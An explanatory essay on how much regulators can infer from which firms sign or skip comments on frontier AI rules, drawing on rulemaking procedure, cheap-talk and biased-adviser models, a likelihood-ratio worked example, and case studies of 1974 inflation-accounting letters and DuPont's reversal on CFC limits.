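# What regulators can infer from which firms sign comments on frontier AI rules

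## What a comment docket records and what a name on it can reveal

A frontier AI rule is a legal requirement on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as a duty to report large training runs to the government, test a model before release, or disclose serious incidents. Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and let anyone respond in writing. These responses, called comments, are kept with the proposal and its supporting documents in a public file called the docket. Companies, trade associations, universities, advocacy groups and private citizens all file comments, mostly under their own names.

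People infer a good deal about a rule from which firms sign comments on it. If the largest AI developers support a reporting rule, one observer may conclude that it is cheap and sensible, and another that it will badly hurt their smaller competitors. If they oppose it, observers may conclude that it would ruin them or that it would constrain them effectively. These are guesses about the rule's effects, based on little more than who signed. Their accuracy depends on why firms sign and how often a given firm would have signed regardless of what the rule did.

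### From proposal to final rule

The notice-and-comment procedure dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that cites the agency's legal authority and gives either the text of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. It then invites interested persons to submit "written data, views, or arguments". After considering these, it issues the final rule with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication.

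The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes the steps that practice has added to this. An agency often begins with informal conversations or an "advance notice", a formal invitation to help shape a proposal before it exists. If the draft rule is significant for economic or policy reasons, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which works for the President, reviews it before publication, and the agency has to estimate costs and benefits and consider alternatives. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, though a complicated rule may stay open for 180 days or more. Some agencies hold hearings or open a second round in which commenters answer one another. OIRA reviews a significant rule again before it becomes final.

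The agency also has to answer its critics. The Act doesn't exactly say so, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review* points out, but the courts require it. In *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the Supreme Court stated that an agency must consider and respond to "significant" comments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Inside the Federal Rulemaking Process* (2021) explains these as comments with new information or analysis, or a reasoned argument for changing the proposal. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to halt enforcement of an air pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned reply to commenters' concerns.

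A comment gets its legal force from its content, so one well-argued letter from an unknown firm can oblige an agency to reply. According to the Office of the Federal Register, an agency must base its final rule on the whole record of comments, data and expert opinion, and may not base it on the number of comments in favour over the number against. An official may privately find it telling that six large developers objected to a rule, but could hardly defend dropping the rule on that ground alone.

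Like a proposed rule, a request for information comes with a notice, a deadline and a docket, but it has no draft text. The agency asks questions and may use the answers for a later rule, guidance or a white paper, or not use them at all. The duties described above apply to proposed rules, so the agency doesn't have to reply to anyone. A signature on a response therefore doesn't show that a firm supports or opposes a particular text, and the firm is free to describe the rule it would like or the one it fears.

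Agencies can also skip the comment stage, leaving no docket to read before the rule takes effect. The Act exempts some subjects, and allows an agency to go straight to a final rule when it has "good cause" to find prior comment impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Government Accountability Office, in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them without first publishing a standalone proposal, 55 of those in response to COVID-19. Most were interim final rules, which take effect first and collect comments afterwards.

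The practice of issuing rules without notice and comment has since spread. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, cite a Union of Concerned Scientists count in which about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 skipped the process. They also describe how the Department of Health and Human Services ended its policy, in place since 1971, of inviting comment even where the Act did not require it. In 2026 a federal district court struck down much of a rule on immigration appeals because the exceptions the government had invoked did not cover it. The government appealed. The Act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions and government contracts, and a government might well choose to regulate frontier AI in these areas.

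### Who files

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent count of comments on AI dockets. It covers 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets from ten agencies, including both proposed rules and requests for information, many of which had led to no regulation. The paper excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals. Removing mass-campaign duplicates and unreadable files left 2,664, of which businesses submitted 709, more than any other group. Whether the public or industry dominates these dockets therefore depends on whether the short comments are counted.

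*Lost in Translation* (2025) compares responses to government calls for comment on AI in three countries. In Australia, individuals made up 36% of respondents (161 people, 47 of them anonymous), firms about 24% and nonprofits about 14%. The mix varied a lot between countries, partly with how each government had publicised its request. If few small firms comment, the reason may as easily be poor outreach as indifference.

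A name on a docket can mean different things depending on who filed the comment. A company that files alone has at least chosen to state its position under its own name. A trade association speaks for its member firms, often without saying which of them agree, so the same comment can represent a member that likes the rule and one that dreads it. A coalition letter puts several organisations' names on a single text, and a reader cannot tell who drafted it and who only agreed to sign. Nonprofits range from groups with their own research staff to groups funded by a company.

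Tran and colleagues found signs of a division of labour between individual businesses and the groups that represent them. In comments of equal length, trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources at about 3.3 times the rate of individual businesses. They suggest that firms rely on informal sources and their own standing, while their associations argue in the legal terms agencies use. If so, the same company may appear in a docket both under its own name and through its association, and an official who counts both comments would count its opinion twice.

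### Three effects and one signature

A rule can have at least three separate effects that a regulator would want to know about. Compliance cost is what firms must spend to obey, including staff, testing, paperwork and delayed products. The effect on competition is how the rule changes the relative positions of firms, including firms that do not exist yet. Harm prevented is the reason for having the rule, and for frontier AI it might mean fewer dangerous releases or earlier warning when something goes wrong.

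A rule's total cost to the industry is easy to confuse with its effect on small firms because costs fall unevenly. Suppose a reporting duty costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of sales for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $10 million. The rule could remove half the entrants even if its total cost were trivial for the industry. US law recognises this problem in a general way. The Small Business Administration's *A Basic Guide to Federal Rulemaking and Small Business* (2024) explains how the Regulatory Flexibility Act makes considering small firms part of rulemaking and gives them opportunities to propose alternatives.

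A signature does not directly reveal what a rule would cost the signatory, what it would cost other firms, or how much harm it would prevent. At best, it shows whether the signatory expects to be better or worse off, an expectation that combines the firm's own costs with whatever it gains or loses from the costs of others. A developer may welcome a rule that costs it a lot if the rule costs its rivals more. The harm prevented barely affects the firm's expectation, except through liability, reputation or its managers' conscience, because the people spared are mostly not its shareholders.

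*Astroturf*, Lyon and Maxwell's formal model of lobbying, gives the example of environmental rules that require the "best available control technology". The equipment costs the same whether the pollutant is deadly or harmless, so the firm has the same reason to object in either case. An official who hears the objection learns about the price of the equipment but not about the harm from the pollutant. The same is true of many duties proposed for AI developers, such as a mandatory test that costs about as much to run on a safe model as on a dangerous one.

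### Why firms sign and why they stay silent

A firm's most obvious reason to comment is what the rule would cost it. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (Libgober and Rashin, 2023) notes that organisations can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on professionally written comments in the hope of concessions. The paper examines 300 comments on 30 financial rules and finds that about 80% were purely informational, offering data or stating preferences, while threats of any kind were rare. Some comments also lay the ground for litigation. Virtually every lawsuit traced in the paper followed a comment from the same organisation that contained a legal threat, although very few such threats ended in court.

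A firm may also support a rule that costs it money because the rule raises its rivals' costs. Economists have offered this as one explanation for why large and small oil producers took different sides over methane limits.

Other signatures have little to do with the rule's effects on the signatory. A company may want to look responsible to customers and employees, or to stay on good terms with an agency that buys from it or licenses it. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019), a review of the evidence, treats lobbying as both a trade in favours and a supply of information, and the text of a letter doesn't show which is going on. A firm or nonprofit may also sign because an ally or a funder asked it to. Lyon and Maxwell's model examines what a firm can do when its own objection carries no information, and treats other interest groups as separate senders whose messages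 might be informative. Advocacy that is paid for or organised to look like independent opinion is usually called astroturfing, and the 2017 net neutrality docket, with its invented names, is an extreme case.

A firm's silence is harder to interpret, because a docket records only those who file. Some firms stay away because the rule does not affect them. Others care a great deal but expect a competitor or an association to make their argument, which spares them the expense and publicity. Still others prefer to lobby in other ways. Agencies hold informal conversations before they propose rules, and Tran and colleagues point out that AI companies have an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. Libgober and Rashin cite an estimate that about half of reported lobbying spending goes toward influencing how laws are carried out after they pass. A company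 that meets regularly with the agency may see no need to file, so regulators can't infer its stake in the rule from its absence.

### Advice from people with a stake

Economists have studied a simplified form of the official's problem since the early 1980s. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver needs to know and sends a message. The receiver then acts, and the action affects both. The message is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, it commits the sender to nothing, and the receiver cannot check it. The problem is whether the receiver can believe any of the message when the two want somewhat different things.

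An official can believe a firm's rough claim about what a rule would cost, even when an exact claim wouldn't be credible. Suppose the firm knows the cost, but the official knows only that any figure from zero to 100 million dollars is equally likely. The official wants to act on the true figure, while the firm wants the official to act as if the cost were 10 million dollars higher. If the official took exact claims at face value, the firm would inflate them, so the official doesn't believe them. In the usual version of the model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the action it wants, the firm can credibly say only whether the cost is below or above 30 million dollars.

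The boundary is 30 million, where the firm has no reason to shade its report. An official who hears "below" acts on 15 million, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" acts on 65 million. A firm whose true cost is exactly 30 million would like the official to act on 40 million, which is equally far from 15 and 65. A firm with a lower cost prefers to say "below" and one with a higher cost prefers to say "above", so the firm tells the truth about which side it is on. The "above" message covers a much wider range, which fits the intuition that "this will be expensive" is a vague statement when it comes from an interested party.

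Crawford and Sobel's general result is that communication can be more informative the more alike the parties' preferences are. Here, if the firm wanted to shift the official by only 2 million, as many as five bands would be possible. If it wanted to shift the official by 25 million or more, none would be, and the official would do as well to ignore the comment. Comments can also be uninformative however alike the preferences are, since an official who ignores every letter gives firms no reason to write carefully.

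Real comments are only partly cheap talk, because an agency can check data and a firm that lies to a regulator it will deal with again takes a risk. But signing a letter somebody else wrote is very close to pure cheap talk. When a firm does spend heavily on a comment, the expense shows that it cares about the outcome but not that its claims are true, because a false comment costs as much to draft as an honest one.

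Crawford and Sobel's result seems to imply that officials should listen to people who share their aims, but Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, complicates that advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's model to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a decision maker in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. An adviser who nearly always favours intervention must have seen something bad to advise against it, whereas a neutral adviser also rejects plenty of merely doubtful plans. But when the biased adviser favours intervention as usual, the decision maker learns almost nothing.

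Calvert shows that under certain reasonable conditions a rational decision maker should practise selective exposure, seeking advice from sources that share his leanings, even when that advice is no easier to get. An official inclined to regulate will probably not change course because a familiar opponent of regulation objects, but might if the objection comes from a safety group that normally wants more regulation.

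Voters seem to reason this way. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that newspaper endorsements moved readers towards the endorsed candidate, but that a Democrat gained less from a left-leaning paper's endorsement than from a neutral or right-leaning one's, and the reverse held for Republicans. According to Nieman Lab's *Newspaper endorsements need to surprise to influence* (2008), the study estimated that in the 2000 presidential election the *New York Times* had a 10% chance of endorsing George W. Bush and the *Dallas Morning News* a 17% chance of endorsing Al Gore. The study measured how endorsements influenced readers, not whether the surprising ones were better advice.

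Calvert's argument is harder to apply to firms because it requires the official to know which way the adviser leans on the question at hand, and a company's general reputation may be a poor guide to that. A firm known for fighting regulation looks like the surprising adviser when it supports a rule, but it may support the rule because it hurts competitors more than it hurts the firm.

### How much one signature should move an official

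The likelihood ratio of a signature measures how much it should change an official's belief in a claim about the rule. It is the chance that the firm would sign if the claim is true, divided by the chance that it would sign if the claim is false. The official writes the belief as odds and multiplies by the ratio. A ratio of one leaves the belief unchanged, even if the firm objects strongly.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a proposed rule is very costly. A firm that habitually opposes regulation would sign a letter against the rule with probability 0.8 if the rule is very costly and 0.6 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.33, so the firm's signature moves the official's odds from 1 to 1.33, and the probability from 50% to 57%. A firm that rarely objects would sign with probability 0.3 if the rule is very costly and 0.05 if it is not. That ratio is 6,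 so its signature would raise the probability from 50% to 86%. The official can do the same calculation when a firm doesn't sign, using the probabilities of not signing.

| Firm | Chance of signing if the rule is very costly | Chance of signing if it is not | Official's belief after it signs | Official's belief after it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual opponent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | 33% |
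| Rare objector | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |

A habitual opponent's silence lowers the official's estimate by 17 points, while its signature raises the estimate by 7, which illustrates Calvert's argument. Silence is this informative only if the official is sure that the firm knew about the rule and had no better way to object, because a habitual opponent that has already made its case in a private meeting will also be missing from the docket.

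The result also depends on the official's initial estimate. If the official had at first thought that only one in ten such rules is very costly, the rare objector's signature would raise the estimate to 40%, and the rule would still more likely than not be affordable.

If ten habitual opponents sign and each decided independently, the official can multiply 1.33 by itself ten times, which gives odds of nearly 18 to 1, or 95%. If instead one trade association drafted the letter and its members sign whatever it drafts, the ten names reflect one decision and the estimate stays near 57%. Most coalition letters presumably lie somewhere between. Ten names that amount to three separate decisions would give 70%. The docket shows the ten names but usually not how many decisions lie behind them, so two officials who read the same docket and do the arithmetic correctly can reach estimates nearly 40 points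 apart, depending on how many decisions they assume.

Regulators also have to redo the calculation for each claim. If a firm would object to a costly testing rule whether or not the tests catch anything, the likelihood ratio for harm prevented is one. Its signature, which led to the 86% figure on cost, is therefore no evidence about whether the tests prevent harm.

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Real ones would have to come from how often a firm objected to rules that proved very costly and how often it objected to rules that proved cheap. Estimating them requires rules old enough that someone has measured their effects, and a public list of who commented on them beforehand.

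## Price-level accounting in 1974, when firms' positions could be predicted from their costs

In a 1970s dispute over inflation accounting, the public record shows which companies sent comment letters, and there is enough financial data to estimate what each had at stake. In February 1974 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes accounting rules for US companies, issued a discussion memorandum on whether firms should restate their accounts for general inflation. The memorandum described the issue neutrally and invited written comments, much like a federal request for information. Later that year the Board issued an exposure draft, the equivalent of a proposed rule, and asked for letters again.

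The Board had more reason than a federal agency to care how many companies were on each side. Saemann (1987), in *A Model of NYSE Firm Manager Position and Participation Choice*, notes that the two bodies that set accounting standards before the Board were replaced partly because they had lost their constituents' support. The corporate letters on the memorandum were nearly two to one against.

### What restating would do to profits

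Ordinary accounts record a machine at the price the firm paid for it, however much prices have risen since. General price-level accounting converts such figures into dollars of equal purchasing power. This raises depreciation, the yearly charge for using up plant and equipment, because the firm calculates it on the restated cost of old assets. The firm also records a loss on its cash and on money owed to it, since inflation reduces the purchasing power of both, and a gain on its own debts, which it will repay in dollars that buy less.

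Suppose a firm reports a profit of $20 million after charging $5 million of depreciation on plant bought before prices rose by half. Price-level accounting would restate the depreciation as $7.5 million, which reduces profit to $17.5 million. If the firm also owes $40 million more than others owe it, and prices rise 10% in the year, it would record a $4 million gain, and its profit would be $21.5 million. A firm with old factories and little debt would therefore look less profitable, while a heavy borrower might look more profitable.

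Managers wrote to the Board about the 1974 proposal even though the restated figures would only have appeared alongside the ordinary accounts. When the Board required inflation adjustments in 1979, it asked large public companies for them only as supplementary information.

### Why a large firm might want lower profits

In *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, Watts and Zimmerman (1978) explained the letters by assuming that managers look after their own wealth. Their model has five factors: taxes, rate regulation, managers' pay, bookkeeping costs and political costs.

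Lower restated profits might eventually have meant lower taxes if Congress had decided to tax the restated figure. McKee (1982) points out in *Preferences for Accounting Standards* that the exposure draft offered no such relief, but a large company might have hoped for it. Regulated utilities had a more direct interest, because a commission that sets prices from reported costs may allow higher prices when reported depreciation rises. A manager whose bonus depends on reported profit, by contrast, loses when it falls. Bookkeeping costs gave every firm some reason to object.

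Political costs are the least obvious of the five. A company that reports very large profits attracts politicians who want to tax it, regulate it or break it up, so it may prefer to look less profitable than it is. McKee's example is Exxon, whose profit for the first quarter of 1980 made news as the highest quarterly profit any publicly held US corporation had reported. A rule on translating foreign currencies accounted for 30% of that profit.

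High reported profits are more politically dangerous for larger firms. Few politicians notice the profits of a small manufacturer, so its managers think mainly about their bonuses and the cost of extra bookkeeping. Watts and Zimmerman therefore predicted that large firms would support the change if it lowered their reported earnings, and that all other firms would oppose it if the extra bookkeeping cost enough to justify lobbying.

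The remaining firms are small ones whose earnings would rise. Their managers might welcome bigger bonuses, but Saemann reports the argument that they would not bother to write, because lobbying costs a small firm too much for what it would gain. If so, nearly all the letters from firms whose earnings would rise should oppose the proposal.

### Thirty-four unregulated firms

Of the 53 companies represented in letters to the Board, 18 favoured price-level accounting, 34 opposed it, and one had an unclear position. The main test covers 34 unregulated firms, nine in favour and 25 against. To estimate the effect on earnings, Watts and Zimmerman used a published procedure for approximating restated income from a firm's ordinary accounts. They applied it to a single year and recorded only whether income rose or fell. Saemann sets out the results by size and direction.

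| Estimated effect on reported earnings | Size of firm | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Large | 7 | 2 |
| Lower | Small | 1 | 16 |
| Higher | Large | 0 | 3 |
| Higher | Small | 1 | 4 |

Among firms whose earnings would fall under price-level accounting, seven of nine large firms supported it, but only one of 17 small firms did. If support were unrelated to size, a split this uneven would occur about once in 2,500 samples. Seven of the eight firms whose earnings would rise opposed it, as predicted, but large and small firms in this group did not differ significantly.

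The full test used discriminant analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of variables that best separates two known groups. The variables included sales, share of industry sales, depreciation, net monetary assets (roughly, cash and money owed to the firm, less its debts) and whether managers had an incentive plan. According to Saemann, the formula classified 32 of the 34 firms correctly.

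That is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing "against" every time would have been right for 25 of them. Predicting support from large firms with falling earnings and opposition from all others would have been right for 30. McKee notes that sales alone explained 20.1% of the variation in positions, compared with 35.8% for all the formula's variables together.

If a firm's exposure predicts its position, an official can also infer the exposure from the position. In this sample, large firms with falling earnings were nearly ten times as likely as other firms to be in favour, which is a high likelihood ratio. But an official already knows which firms are large, so a letter is useful only for what it adds to that. All seven large supporters had falling earnings, while three of the five large opponents had rising ones. Small firms' letters added almost nothing, since 16 of the 20 small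 opponents had falling earnings, about the same share as among all small firms (17 of 22).

The Board could thus infer something about a large company's accounts from its letter, but not whether restated figures would help investors understand companies better, because investors' understanding is not among the five factors.

Four firms did not fit the simple rule. Two large firms opposed the change although it would lower their earnings, and two small firms supported it. By Calvert's reasoning about advisers who go against their leanings, the Board should have read these four letters most carefully. Perhaps the two large firms had noticed a flaw in the method serious enough to outweigh the political advantage of lower earnings.

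Or perhaps the estimates of their earnings were wrong. McKee re-estimated the effects with a procedure closer to the Board's exposure draft, and the direction changed for six of the 30 firms checked. Watts and Zimmerman had recorded higher earnings for Texaco and Rockwell International, but McKee estimated that the two companies' 1974 earnings would have fallen by 12.4% and 16%, respectively. The companies' own restated figures for 1979 were also lower, by 12% and 17%. Texaco was one of the country's largest companies, so it was presumably among the three large opponents with rising earnings. If McKee is right, Texaco's letter contradicted the theory it had seemed to confirm. An official surprised by a signature should likewise consider whether they misjudged the firm's exposure.

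### The same model on eighty letters

Watts and Zimmerman tested their formula on the firms they had used to build it, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. They knew this, but had too few firms to set some aside. McKee left out one firm at a time, rebuilt the formula from the rest and used it to classify the missing firm. On 30 of the original companies, a slightly modified version of the formula got eight wrong, or 27%. McKee counted ten of the 30 as supporters, so guessing "against" for every firm would have got ten wrong. The 1978 table has only nine supporters in all, so McKee seems to have interpreted at least one letter differently from Watts and Zimmerman.

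McKee then tested the model on the much larger sample of letters about the exposure draft, from 64 firms against and 16 in favour. The model misclassified 31 of the 80 firms, or 39%, while guessing that every firm was opposed would have misclassified only 16. Adding variables for the volatility and growth of earnings and for the firm's debt raised the number of errors to 47.

Saemann reports that McKee, Bell and Boatsman made a further attempt in 1984, using a statistical method better suited to the data and measuring the size of the long-run change in earnings as well as its direction. The model improved but still performed very differently on the two sets of letters.

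One explanation McKee offers for the poor predictions is that managers judge an accounting proposal largely on its theoretical merits, but also consider how hard it would be to apply. If so, corporate letters contain more information about the quality of a rule than Watts and Zimmerman's theory implies. But the poor predictions are weak evidence for this, because they could also result from crude estimates of what each firm stood to lose, or from a proposal that mattered little to most firms. Saemann suggests that price-level accounting, which left the main accounts unchanged, may never have created the costs that the theory relies on.

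Rules that changed the main accounts gave somewhat better results. Saemann reports a 1982 study by Lasater of a rule on counting interest as part of an asset's cost. Its models correctly predicted whether managers would write, and which side they would take, in more than 74% of cases. Only a firm's debt relative to its equity individually predicted its side, and size made no significant difference. An official therefore can't use the same formula for every rule, and has to work out each time which kind of exposure matters.

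Firm size predicts positions in several of these studies, but this does not show that fear of political costs is the reason. When Saemann surveyed managers about a 1985 proposal on pension accounting, those at larger firms expected higher political costs, but also higher costs in dealing with labour and in administration.

In their review of the field, *Positive Accounting Theory*, Watts and Zimmerman (1990) accept much of this criticism. They call for a tighter link between the theory and the tests, and for less error in measuring the variables. They also warn that a firm's debt, pay plans and accounting methods are parts of one set of arrangements and can all shift in response to an outside change, such as a new invention or deregulation, so a correlation between debt and a preferred accounting method needn't mean that one causes the other.

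They still defend the main idea. Other researchers had repeatedly found, in different settings, that a firm's size and debt are related to its accounting methods, mostly in the same direction, and nobody had tested a rival set of explanations. However, that evidence mostly concerns the methods firms adopt for their own books. It supports the claim that exposure shapes behaviour, but not the prediction about exposure-draft letters, which failed.

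### Who wrote and who did not

All these tests of positions leave out companies that never wrote letters. Saemann describes a 1981 study in which Zmijewski and Hagerman compared the unregulated companies in the 1978 sample with a random selection of industrial firms. The letter writers were larger and more likely to use accounting methods that all pushed profits in the same direction, whether up or down, rather than a mix. Industry concentration, risk and capital intensity made no detectable difference.

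Firms at the extremes were therefore more likely to write, and a model built on their letters may not describe other firms. Also, if small firms that like a rule find it too expensive to say so, as the 1978 theory holds, the letters would be heavily against the rule even if many companies were content with it.

Saemann checked this directly in a pension survey that asked managers of NYSE-listed companies for their views, whether or not they had filed a letter. Those who had filed tended to be opponents, so the letters overstated corporate opposition. The costs managers expected helped predict whether they had written to the Board but did not significantly predict which side they took.

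## CFC limits in the 1980s and an industry that changed sides

The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) fought limits on their products for more than a decade and then supported them. Governments later imposed much stricter limits than those the industry had first opposed. The same firms gave officials two opposite signals, and later evidence shows how reliable each was.

CFCs are synthetic chemicals that don't burn, aren't toxic and absorb heat well. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, to blow plastic foam for insulation and furniture, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974, 56% of US output of the two main types went into spray cans. Five US companies made CFCs. *There's Money in the Air*, a business history by Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), reports that DuPont had more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's by the mid-1970s.

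In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs are stable enough to drift intact into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A free oxygen atom then combines with the captured one, which releases the chlorine to react again, so one chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

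DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat. It also warned of economic damage, estimating in 1975 that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. Consumers and consumer-goods companies began to abandon CFC sprays before the US government banned most of them in 1978. Spray cans soon accounted for only about 5% of US CFC output.

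### The 1980 notice

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned next to the remaining uses. Blum (1980), in *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, announced that the agency would propose holding US production at its 1979 level, about 551 million pounds a year. The agency issued a formal advance notice of proposed rulemaking in October.

*EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*, a 1981 article by Rabin, a law professor who had recently been a fellow at EPA, explains the agency's thinking. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated that emissions at the 1977 rate would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer, give or take 11.5 points, and US production was growing by about 7% a year. EPA leaned towards a freeze enforced through permits that CFC users could trade, with deeper cuts once other countries acted. It rejected large cuts by the United States alone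 because it calculated that, if other countries did nothing, even an immediate 70% cut in US emissions would reduce the eventual loss of ozone only from 32% to 26%.

DuPont, other producers and major users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy in 1980 to resist the new limits. The chemical industry argued that the government should wait until measurements showed significant ozone loss. Rabin objected that by then emissions might already have passed a tolerable level. The Alliance also sued EPA for documents about the planned rule (ELR, *Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy v. Costle*, 1986). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group on the other side, recalls in *Clean Air Warrior* that the Alliance tried to scare everyone whose job depended on air conditioning or aerosols.

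Producers and users were united against the freeze, but this gave officials little reason to conclude that it would be ruinous. The industry had organised its opposition through one body, so its members' letters were not independent. An association formed to fight a rule will also oppose it whether it is cheap or expensive, so the likelihood ratio for high cost is close to one.

DuPont's record on CFCs was a better guide to interpreting its objection than its reputation for supporting environmental law. The company had helped draft the Toxic Substances Control Act, and in 1980 it broke with its trade association to support a bill making companies pay to clean up hazardous waste. By Calvert's reasoning, an objection from such a firm should count for a lot. But Maxwell and Briscoe note that DuPont supported progressive laws in general while resisting specific rules on its own products.

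The freeze never took effect. The Reagan administration had little sympathy for it, and new Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the estimated ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

### From opposition to phase-out

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued EPA in 1984. It argued that the 1980 notice amounted to a finding of danger, so the agency had to regulate or formally withdraw the notice. The Alliance joined NRDC and EPA in a 1985 settlement that set deadlines for a decision. That same year, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole, which no model had predicted.

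In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the evidence. They concluded that growth in CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested, and senior managers agreed that production should stay at existing levels. In September the Alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont then revealed its own policy change. DuPont had been working inside the Alliance to win over CFC users and had deliberately let it speak first, so an official could easily have mistaken the two announcements for independent endorsements.

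DuPont now accepted a worldwide freeze, roughly like the one EPA had wanted for the United States in 1980. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted limits, but only ones that allowed some growth.

The Montreal Protocol, concluded in September 1987, went further. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then required cuts to 80% of that level in 1993 and 50% in 1998. DuPont supported the treaty but still maintained that the science justified a limit but not an immediate reduction. When EPA proposed a rule to carry out the treaty, 497 individuals, companies and public agencies sent written comments.

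In March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000, and President George Bush later moved the US deadline to the end of 1995.

### Science, fear and profit

DuPont's executives attributed their decisions to the science. Dwight Bedsole, a company official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. The timing supports this account, as does the presence of McFarland, a DuPont scientist, as the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel. DuPont's scientists had also learned in 1986 that growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of the aerosol market.

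DuPont first changed sides while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. Research flights in 1987 provided strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. A manager at ICI, a British competitor, didn't see a major shift in DuPont's 1988 announcement that it would stop making CFCs, because it had long been clear that they would eventually be phased out.

Fear of harsher rules better explains why the industry changed sides in 1986. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating, and the court settlement committed the agency to a decision. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. They also remembered that US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European firms went on selling CFCs for sprays.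 A treaty would bind the Europeans too, and DuPont supported one only after US officials assured the company that European producers would gain no advantage.

The third explanation is profit. The aerosol ban had left US producers with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices had stayed flat for more than a decade. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Producers expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs. At five times the price, a company could sell a fifth of the volume and earn the same revenue, and the substitutes were difficult enough to make that few competitors would follow.

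*Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998) dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s, which is too early to support the version of the profit story in which DuPont gave up CFCs because its patents were running out. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not mattered, though a company would probably say so in any case.

DuPont had dropped its research on CFC substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while cheap CFCs were available, so it could profit from substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs. Once it expected restrictions, it had good reason to prefer a treaty that also applied to its competitors and gave it time to build new plants.

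Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary for the Montreal Protocol. We can't tell from one treaty whether it would have failed if any one of these had been missing, but their account fits the sequence of events better than DuPont's.

### Forecast and actual costs

The industry's $8 billion figure measured the size of everything connected with CFCs, not the cost of limiting them. It would approximate that cost only if the refrigerators, air conditioners and foam disappeared along with the chemical. *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981), a RAND Corporation study meant to assist the federal rulemaking, estimated the cost of a limit directly. It projected that holding production at its 1980 level would cost the US economy $275 million over the decade if firms and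 consumers adapted early, and up to $342 million if they adapted slowly. The higher figure is around $30 million a year, less than half of one per cent of $8 billion.

Palmer and Quinn also expected the cap to make CFCs scarcer and raise their price, which would transfer wealth from the industries that used them, and from those industries' customers, to others. Users thus had good reason to oppose the rule, even though it cost the country as a whole little.

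Nobody can check the RAND forecast directly, because the 1980 cap never took effect. Maxwell and Briscoe describe how the much stricter phase-out went, but give no total in dollars. Demand for the two main CFCs fell even faster than DuPont had expected. The high price of substitutes wasn't a serious obstacle, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of most products that contained them. If a $500 refrigerator held $1 worth of CFC, for example, a substitute at ten times the price would add $9, less than 2%. Existing equipment was a bigger concern, and DuPont's 1988 announcement alarmed major users who needed CFCs to service billions of dollars' worth of it.

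Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for a new chemical, which destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. EPA also had trouble keeping up with the changes. In its August 1988 impact analysis, it had to revise its cost estimates to include technologies that had been unknown when it prepared the draft, along with information from public comments.

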